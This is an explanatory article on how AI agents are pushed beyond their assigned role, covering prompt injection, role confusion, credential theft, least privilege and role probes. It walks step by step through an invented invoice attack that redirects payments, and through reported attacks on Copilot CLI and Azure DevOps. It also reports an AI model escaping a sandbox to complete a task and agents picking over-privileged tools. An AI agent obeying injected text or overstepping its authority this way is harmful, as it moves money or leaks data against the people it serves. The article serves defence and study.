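# How AI agents are led to act beyond their assigned role: prompt injection, role confusion, credential theft and runtime limits on authority

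## An agent's role, its permissions and the gap between them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results to carry out a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and process paperwork. Agents need access to other systems to do this work, so whoever deploys an agent gives it credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that a request is authorized. Those credentials usually permit more than the job needs. An attacker who can steer the agent or steal its credentials can use the extra permissions.

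Attackers reach that surplus by three main routes. In prompt injection, the model treats text from a source without authority as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an invoice. In role confusion, the model mistakes where a text came from and gives it authority it does not have. In credential theft, the attacker steals the credentials that grant access. Developers train models to resist the first two, but many defenders also want runtime authority limits, which are restrictions that software outside the model enforces while the agent works, whatever the model concludes. The ideas behind such limits come from the operating-system security of the 1970s, but the scale is new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that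 developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world instead of only looking things up.

### The agent loop

Take an invented accounts assistant at a mid-sized firm. Its job is to match suppliers' invoices to the firm's purchase orders and draft a list of payments, which a manager then checks and pays. A single run goes like this:

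1. An employee asks for this week's payment list. The harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop, sends the model that request along with its standing instructions and a description of every tool it may call.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks to read the invoices for certain dates.
3. The harness picks up the call and sends it to the accounts system with a credential attached.
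4. The accounts system checks the credential, runs the operation and returns the invoices.
5. The harness adds the invoices to everything the model has received so far and sends it all back.
6. The model proposes another call, and the cycle repeats until it replies with a finished list.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model requests a tool call and other software runs it; the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. For some tools, such as web search, the model's developer runs the operation on its own servers, and several rounds of calls can pass before the customer's software receives anything, but the model still only produces the requests. A tool call is therefore text until another program acts on it, and that program can reject it. Surapani and colleagues likewise distinguish a model's decision to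 call a tool from a decision to authorise the call.

The model does not need to see the credential in step 3, but whether it can access one depends on how engineers design the system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote in a single container, where that code could read the credentials. Anthropic then moved the credentials out of reach in two ways. For code repositories, the setup software uses the access token to connect the workspace before the agent starts, so the agent never handles the token. For other services, a vault outside the workspace holds the credentials, and a proxy (a go-between program) fetches the right one for each call.

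*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes access that a user delegates to an agent from access that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity. In the typical deployment it describes, the issuer sets the limits of the access at the start, and the part of the agent that chooses actions cannot see those limits.

### Role, permission and authority

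"Role" has two unrelated meanings in this field. An agent's assigned role is the job someone has given it and the actions that job justifies. A message role is a label in the model's input that marks a piece of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The labels vary between developers. One of OpenAI's interfaces labels a tool's output "tool", while Anthropic's format puts the output inside a message labelled "user", in a block that identifies it as a tool result. In Anthropic's format, a supplier's invoice returned by a tool therefore reaches the accounts assistant under the same "user" label as the employee's request, and only the block marks it as a tool result.

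An agent's permissions are what its credentials and tools technically let it do, while its authority is what a person or policy entitled to decide has allowed it to do for this task. Principals are the people, organisations and programs whose authority counts. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, from the human user down to the tool.

Older computer security had less need to distinguish permission from authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's still widely cited 1975 tutorial, defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information, and "permission" as a particular form of allowed access. Under those definitions, what the machine lets you do is nearly the same as what someone has authorised you to do. The remaining difference is mostly harmless with human staff, because a clerk whose login happens to open the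 payroll files knows not to browse them while matching invoices, even though the rule is unwritten. An agent has to infer that rule from whatever text is in its context.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. Nik Kale, an engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, gives a hypothetical case. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, hidden instructions in the document lead it to change a customer's e-mail address and trigger a password reset, and every credential along the way is valid. The services correctly identify the agent, but none of them checks whether anyone asked for the change. The agent's error is authority confusion, which means treating content that suggests an action as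 sufficient justification for taking it.

### Excess permission

The firm's administrator set up the accounts assistant by copying an accounts manager's access profile. The manager performs all ten of the actions below each month, but the assistant's role needs only four of them.

| Operation | What it does | Needed for the role? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Opens suppliers' invoices | Yes |
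| Read purchase orders | Opens the firm's own orders | Yes |
| Record a match | Links an invoice to an order | Yes |
| Draft a payment list | Writes a proposal for the manager | Yes |
| Change bank details | Edits the account a supplier is paid into | No |
| Add a supplier | Creates a new payee | No |
| Approve a payment list | Signs off a draft | No |
| Release a payment | Moves money | No |
| Send e-mail | Writes to anyone, inside or outside the firm | No |
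| Read payroll records | Opens staff salaries and bank accounts | No |

Excess permission is the set of actions an agent is permitted to take, P, minus the set that task t justifies, J(t). Here the excess, E(t) = P − J(t), is six operations. The definition has to depend on the task. If the manager asked the assistant to e-mail a supplier about a missing order number, for example, sending that e-mail would be within its role for that task. *SkillScope* (2026) applies the same idea to agent "skills", the bundles of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent, and treats the same action as legitimate under one request and excessive under another.

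Counting operations understates the gap, though. Parkinson and colleagues count pairs of an operation and a resource, and include everything the agent can bring about through any credential or tool server it can reach. By this count, reading this week's invoices and reading every invoice since the firm was founded are different permissions. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through a common type of access token. The token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools and access to that repository.

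Removing the excess permissions would limit the damage the assistant could do, but would not make it safe. With only the four operations it needs, it could still draft a payment against a fake invoice. The worst it could do is put a false line on a list that a manager reads before any money moves.

Organisations granted excess permissions long before they used agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is specific to agents, but agents run on the same infrastructure and inherit its permission practices. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It argues that enterprises settled for granting access by job role because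 nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. It adds that an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out new permissions for each task.

How well that works depends on whether anyone can tell in advance what a task will need. This is easy for the accounts assistant, whose job barely changes from week to week, but much harder for a general-purpose agent. In one reported attack, an instruction in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private code. Parkinson and colleagues note that a read-only token would have stopped the attack, but that the same user's next request, to fix a failing build, would have needed write access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask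 industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Researchers therefore need to measure how much legitimate work a restriction prevents, as well as how many attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign task completion is the share of legitimate tasks an agent still finishes with a defence in place. An agent without any tools would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also complete no legitimate tasks.

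### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them underlie most current work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Designers must therefore justify any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, and they need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

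That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The standard illustration is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) sets the events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

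The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had its licence and allowed the write. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the compiler would need updating whenever another appeared. The output code was correct when it was written and became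 wrong when somebody granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening a file kept growing, until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write it down.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the user would give it a ticket for the output file. The user could not give it a ticket for BILL without already having one.

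In the sense the field took from this story, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The operating system at Tymshare checked the request and correctly found that the compiler had permission to write to BILL. The check went wrong because it treated the compiler as the source of a request that came from the user.

The accounts assistant is in much the same position as the compiler when an invoice contains text that reads like an instruction, but in one respect it is worse off. Each write in the compiler's code had a single known purpose, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives the employee's request and the supplier's invoice as one stretch of text. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a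 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of this one. David C hedges this judgement, which is about current models. Hardy's remedy does not depend on it, because it applies outside the model. The assistant would have access to this week's invoices and the draft list, but no general authority over the accounts system.

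### Jailbreaks and agents that overstep unprompted

People often mention jailbreaks alongside prompt injection. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the output itself is the harm. Releasing a payment is normally allowed, and the firm does it every week. The accounts assistant's payment is wrong because nobody with authority asked for it. A user can jailbreak a chatbot that has no tools, whereas a model needs tools to move money.

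Agents also exceed their role when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Its examples of misbehaviour include an Anthropic model that escaped a sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it, to complete a task. Less dramatic overreach seems to be common. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They report that across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) also found such excessive choices across model families under ordinary conditions.

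Agents may choose over-privileged tools partly because they lack information about each tool's privileges. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. Many over-privileged choices remained, and they recommend the labels as a low-effort complement to enforcement. Limits enforced outside the model work regardless of the cause. Anthropic observes that nobody can extract a credential from a sandbox that never contained it, whether the attempt starts with a user, a resourceful model or an attacker.

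What goes wrong depends on the attacker's route. Injected text changes what the agent tries to do. For example, the accounts assistant reads an invoice and then tries to change a supplier's bank details. Role confusion changes whose instructions the agent follows, so it treats a line from the invoice as if the employee had written it. The two often occur together. Credential theft can bypass the agent altogether. Someone who copies the assistant's token can call the accounts system directly and use all ten operations, without a model that might refuse the request.

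## Prompt injection: how text an agent reads comes to direct its actions

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's support bot to ignore the shop's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text for an agent to find. The indirect form matters more here because agents spend much of their time reading what other people wrote, and the user is usually an honest employee who is unaware that anything is wrong.

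The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post of 12 September 2022. A typical target then was a simple app that pasted a user's message below the developer's instructions and sent both to a model. An attacker could make such an app print something embarrassing, but seldom much worse. In 2023, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are hidden in outside material that an application adds to the model's input. Agents have since gained tools that let them take actions, so an attacker can now use the same weakness to move money or publish private code.

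### From an invoice to a changed bank account

Suppose someone wants the accounts assistant to redirect a supplier's payments. The attack would go like this:

1. The attacker sends the firm an ordinary-looking invoice that also contains text addressed to any AI system that reads it. The accounts system files it with the rest.
2. An employee asks for this week's payment list, and the assistant calls the tool that reads invoices, as its role requires.
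3. The accounts system returns the invoice and the harness adds it to the model's input. That input is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model works with. The employee's request and the attacker's text are both in it.
4. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. If the attacker's text sways it, it proposes a change to a supplier's bank details instead of matching the next invoice to an order.
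5. The harness attaches the assistant's credential and sends the call. The credential permits the change, so the accounts system makes it.
6. The model goes back to matching invoices and delivers a payment list with the right suppliers and the right amounts. The manager approves it, and the money goes to the attacker's account.

The accounts system logs a change by the assistant, made with a valid credential during a session that an employee started. The attacker has not broken into anything or stolen a password.

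Only step 4 is uncertain, because current models often ignore such text. The next section explains how they come to mistake its source. Everything after step 4 is conventional software carrying out a permitted request. If the assistant had only the four operations its job requires, it could still propose the same change, but the accounts system would reject it. David C suggests that designers estimate the damage by imagining the attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. For the accounts assistant, that means all ten operations, including releasing payments.

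### Where the text gets in

Any source that adds text to the model's input can carry an injection. These sources differ in who can write to them and in what the agent can usually do by the time it reads them.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | Authority it tends to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who runs a site or can post on one | The user's logged-in accounts, or the files on a developer's machine |
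| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address | The mailbox and any company files the assistant can search |
| Code repositories | Anyone who can report a problem or propose a change | A developer's or build system's rights over code and stored secrets |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The other tools connected to the same agent |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text led the agent to save a note | Whatever the agent can do in later sessions |
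| Skill files | The skill's author | The permissions of the agent that loads the skill |
| Other agents | Anyone who can influence the first agent | The permissions of the agent that receives its message |

Web pages are the easiest place to plant text, and a coding agent that reads one can be led to leak sensitive files. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, explains that such an agent usually runs under the developer's account, so it can open every file the developer can. Heaton describes a test by the security firm Adversa AI on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. The researchers had the agent read a single web page while it was in a mode that carries out steps without asking for approval. Within 28 seconds it had sent a file of production passwords and keys to the attacker's server, and nothing on the screen showed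 that a file had left the machine. One model followed the page's instructions in half the attempts and two others refused, but a user who leaves model selection on automatic cannot see which model is running.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for prompt injection. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool's server supplies a description that helps the model decide when to use it. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) warned that malicious MCP servers could expose customer data in ways organisations did not expect. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* relays a more recent example from the company, in which a finance agent much like the accounts assistant has tools for vendor records and e-mail, plus an outside service that adds detail to invoices. The service keeps its visible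 name and summary but changes its description, so that the agent collects data on unpaid invoices and includes it in the next request to the service. To the user, the task seems to finish normally. The example is an illustration, not a reported incident, but it shows why approving a tool once, at installation, is a weak safeguard. The description, which exists to influence which tools the model calls, can change afterwards.

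An injection can persist in an agent's memory or in messages between agents after the document that carried it is gone. If an accounts assistant reads a malicious invoice and saves a false note about where a supplier wants its payments sent, deleting the invoice does not delete the note. In the next session, the assistant finds the claim in its own records, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it. A summary from another agent can hide the source in the same way. The purchasing department's agent may be legitimate and still pass on injected text from a supplier's website.

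### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" is modeled on SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL can write part of the command. An attacker could use a single form field to read or alter the entire database.

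Developers have a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database interprets the command before filling the blanks, so the visitor's text cannot change what the command does. The fix doesn't depend on recognising malicious input, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

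David C wrote the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 analysis because many security professionals with web experience assumed that prompt injection was the same sort of problem as SQL injection. A database treats commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A developer can tell the model that the next passage is an invoice and contains no instructions, or wrap the passage in a label, but the model processes the warning and the label as more tokens. How much they affect its output depends on what the model learned in training.

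For the same reason, David C expects only partial success from the main lines of research, which are detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data, and marking the data more clearly. Each tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. David C accepts that marking can make an attack harder, but warns against products that promise to stop prompt injection altogether.

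A low enough failure rate may be as good as a guarantee against accidents, but not against an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends a hundred invoices has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests. By contrast, repeated attempts give an attacker no advantage against a parameterised query.

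David C therefore wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and contain no language model. One rule of thumb in the post, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice but may not edit the firm's payment records, so an assistant that has just read the supplier's invoice should not be able to edit them either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from drafting the payment list, since no supplier may do that. A firm that adopted it would have to use separate parts of the system to read invoices and to act on them. David C suggests that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

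SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, because developers had by then built SQL into a great many websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

### The Azure DevOps case

On 21 July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security published an attack on developers who use AI coding agents with Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. The attack used a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a small change with a tidy description that also contained a comment browsers do not display. The human reviewer could not see the comment, but the reviewer's coding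 agent fetched the description's underlying text, which included it.

The attack misused the reviewer's authority, making the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that the agent worked with the reviewing developer's own permissions, which extended beyond the project under review. In the researchers' proof of concept, the agent used those permissions to read data from other projects and leak it. The person who wrote the pull request needed no access to those projects.

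Microsoft had already built a guardrail against this kind of attack, called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can more easily tell it from instructions. But Microsoft had applied it unevenly and left pull request descriptions unmarked. Every tool that returns text needs this protection, so it is easy to miss one, and an attacker has to find only one unprotected tool. Marking those descriptions too would make the attack harder but not impossible. A narrower credential would have protected the other projects whatever the model did. Reviewing one pull request justifies permission to read the proposed change and the code around it, and perhaps to post a comment, but not access to every other project the developer can open.

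Vendors do not consistently treat such findings as security flaws. According to Heaton, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, declined to class the Copilot CLI attack as a vulnerability and pointed to the user's own choices. That argument has some merit, since the user had turned off approval requests. But the user could not see whether the session was running on a model that refused the attack or on one that followed it half the time. By contrast, a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520.

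### What attackers have tried so far

Researchers demonstrated the Azure DevOps and Copilot CLI attacks, which shows that such attacks can work but not that anyone is using them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of the public web for planted injections and provides the best evidence of what people actually plant.

They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. The search returned 31,206 candidates. Reviewers sorted these, partly in groups, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection. This left 15,387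 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Pages containing injections are rare as a share of the web, though Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread. The Common Crawl portion contained 9,676 affected pages, about eight in every million. The practice does seem to last, since about 65% of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

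The purposes are more surprising than the total. Some injections fall under more than one heading, so the counts below overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
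| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Site operators themselves placed 78% of the injections, and the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. Much of this reflects a dispute between publishers and AI companies over who may use web content. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions. Another 157 were attempts to make the receiving system run destructive commands. Forty-eight promoted job candidates to automated screening systems, which is the textbook example in David C's post.

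About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half of all the injections were in response headers, the technical information a web server sends before a page. A browser never displays these headers, and an agent receives them only if its browsing tool passes them to the model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). When they received the page as plain text, they complied in 3.9% of runs, and small models complied in 8%. The rate across all models fell to 1.1% when the page's HTML code was intact, probably because the code shows that the author had hidden the passage. Some of that apparent resistance came from errors, which ended a fifth of the HTML runs, typically because the page was too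 long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These rates come from summarization tasks, where the worst result is a bad summary. Khodayari and colleagues did not test agents with tools, and they do not claim that a model which follows an injection while summarizing would also act on one if it had tools. Most of the injections were also crude, fixed strings not tailored to a particular agent, and a determined attacker would write better ones.

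The search method also limits the findings. Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound because they could not detect injections in images, in unfamiliar wording, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show AI agents a different page from the one everyone else sees. Because they searched for stock phrases, their collection probably also makes injections look more alike than they are. They report that 54 templates cover 95% of cases and that 99% openly try to replace the model's task, and they suggest that defenders target those patterns first. A filter built on the templates would remove many existing injections but do little against an attacker who rewords the text, which is why David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

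Prompt injection appears to be becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl data in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a real case in which someone hid text in a GitHub issue, a public report of a problem, to target an AI bot that handled new issues. The bot could search the project's files, read them and open pull requests. The project was a copy of a well-known documentation project, and Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which text worked before disclosing or exploiting it. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

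These are signs of intent and rehearsal. Neither the web survey nor the GitHub case identifies anyone who lost money or data, and the existence of a tool doesn't show that anyone has used it successfully. However, the lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence of safety, because a successful injection leaves few traces. In the accounts assistant's case, the firm would see a routine change by an authorised program, and might learn of the theft only when the supplier complained about an unpaid bill. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output along with every tool call, and watching failed calls especially closely. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get the text right, and the failed ones may be the firm's only warning.

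## Role confusion: how a model judges who is speaking

The invoice attack works only if the model treats a supplier's text as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. The harness labels the source of every message using a chat template, a set of rules that puts tags around each message to mark its message role. Role confusion happens when the model mistakes the source despite these tags.

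The tags themselves are hard to forge because modern templates build them around special tokens that only the template can insert. If someone types the same characters into an invoice, the software converts them to ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could therefore identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role named after it. A two-layer network could do this. Yet the researchers deceived every model they tested about who had written a passage.

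### The instruction hierarchy

Tags identify a speaker but provide no rule for resolving conflicts between speakers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from a stranger. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To resolve such conflicts, they ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow that ranking.

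Wallace and colleagues trained the model to respond to a lower-ranked instruction according to whether it fitted with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply. To teach this, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. When an instruction did not fit, they trained the model to answer as though it had not seen that instruction. They treated every instruction in a tool's output as one that did not fit. The trained model resisted some kinds of attack that its training had not included, but it also refused some harmless requests.

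OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions from role i allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

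In words, a lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can obey it without breaking anything above it.

This rule covers only conflicting instructions, which is not enough for the accounts assistant. An instruction in an invoice to change bank details does not contradict the employee's request for a payment list, since the assistant could do both. Taken literally, the rule would allow the assistant to follow the invoice's instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the model to ignore unrelated instructions as well as contradictory ones. Both versions of the rule assume that the model can correctly identify which role each passage belongs to.

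### Misperception or disobedience

Models often break the ranking, and it is hard to tell why from their behaviour. A system message comes first, carries a system tag and reads like a policy, so any of the three could explain why a model ignores it. To separate them, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how each one reached the model. They scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download).

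The order of instructions mattered a great deal. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions in the same message, between 72% and 95% followed the first. The effect of the system role varied by model family. In every model from Alibaba's Qwen family, an instruction at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later messages. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it won most of them, counting only the cases in which the model acted. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models gave more weight to a plain-text description of a message's source than to the tag that is supposed to establish it. A policy in the real system or developer message won less often than the same text in a user message with a written label, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations tested.

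*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the instruction ranking slightly better when the higher- and lower-ranked instructions were in different languages, with an average gain of 3 points. Language has no bearing on authority, but a change of language makes the boundary between two speakers easier to spot.

None of this shows what goes wrong inside the model. An assistant that follows instructions in an invoice may have mistaken the text for the employee's request, or it may have correctly recognized the text as tool output and followed it anyway. Clearer marking of sources would help with the first failure but do little for the second. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model misperceives who is speaking, and they built a tool to measure this.

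### How role probes work

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from those numbers. Ye and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, that did not come from conversations.
2. They made a copy of each passage for every role and wrapped it in that role's tags. The five roles were system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and the model's answer. This produced about 1,250 sequences for each model.
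3. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded the hidden state of every token in the passage, leaving out the tags.
4. At each layer they studied, they trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's hidden state which tags surrounded it.
5. They applied the classifier to new text. For each token, it gives a probability for every role, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness". For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*). "Toolness" and "Systemness" work the same way. When they write that a model perceives text as coming from a user, they mean that its hidden states resemble those that user tags produce.

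The copies have to be identical because tags and style go together in real conversations, where text in user tags tends to look like questions or requests. A probe trained on real chats could score well by recognising questions instead of tags. When the wording is identical, the probe can only use the tags. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that a passage's position would give no clue. They accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real conversations, which were not part of its training.

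### Style against tags

The main experiment used user messages from 200 real conversations. Ye and colleagues measured their Userness once with the correct tags and once with the whole conversation inside tool tags. The second case is roughly like an invoice containing text that reads like an employee's request. If models judged the speaker by the tags, Userness should have dropped to almost zero in that case. The table gives averages from a middle layer of each model.

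| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Even with the wrong tag, user-style text still scored 76% to 88% as user text. In gpt-oss-120b, the wrong tag lowered the score by only three points. The probes also recovered most of the role structure when the researchers removed the tags, although the probes had learned to detect only the tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models do not distinguish between text that is tagged as user text and text that sounds like a user. The tag and the style shift the hidden state in the same direction, and the style shifts it further. They also found that text resembling a model's own reasoning gained the authority of that reasoning.

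To test whether the measurement predicts behaviour, the researchers asked a test agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page. The agent could open a file of simulated credentials, and the page contained a hidden command to send that file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but wrote 212 variants of the surrounding text, which suggested different sources for the command or none. They measured the average Userness of the command alone, before the agent had produced any output, and then checked whether the file left the machine.

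Across 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the lowest Userness band to 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the command's claimed source, which could explain some of the rise if commands labelled as the user's make better attacks. Ye and colleagues estimate that ten extra points of Userness multiply the odds of success by about 1.8.

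The probe results may also explain why system prompts lose force as they get longer. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depends mostly on how early a token comes. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a genuine, correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The genuine prompt scored about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, its score fell quickly along its length. If the accounts assistant runs on such a model, a ban on changing bank details may carry less weight on the third page of its instructions than in the first line. Behavioural results are consistent with this. Laddha and colleagues found that, in every configuration, models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in a system message. But Ye and colleagues tested only one model here, and they warn that developers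 train models to handle system prompts in very different ways.

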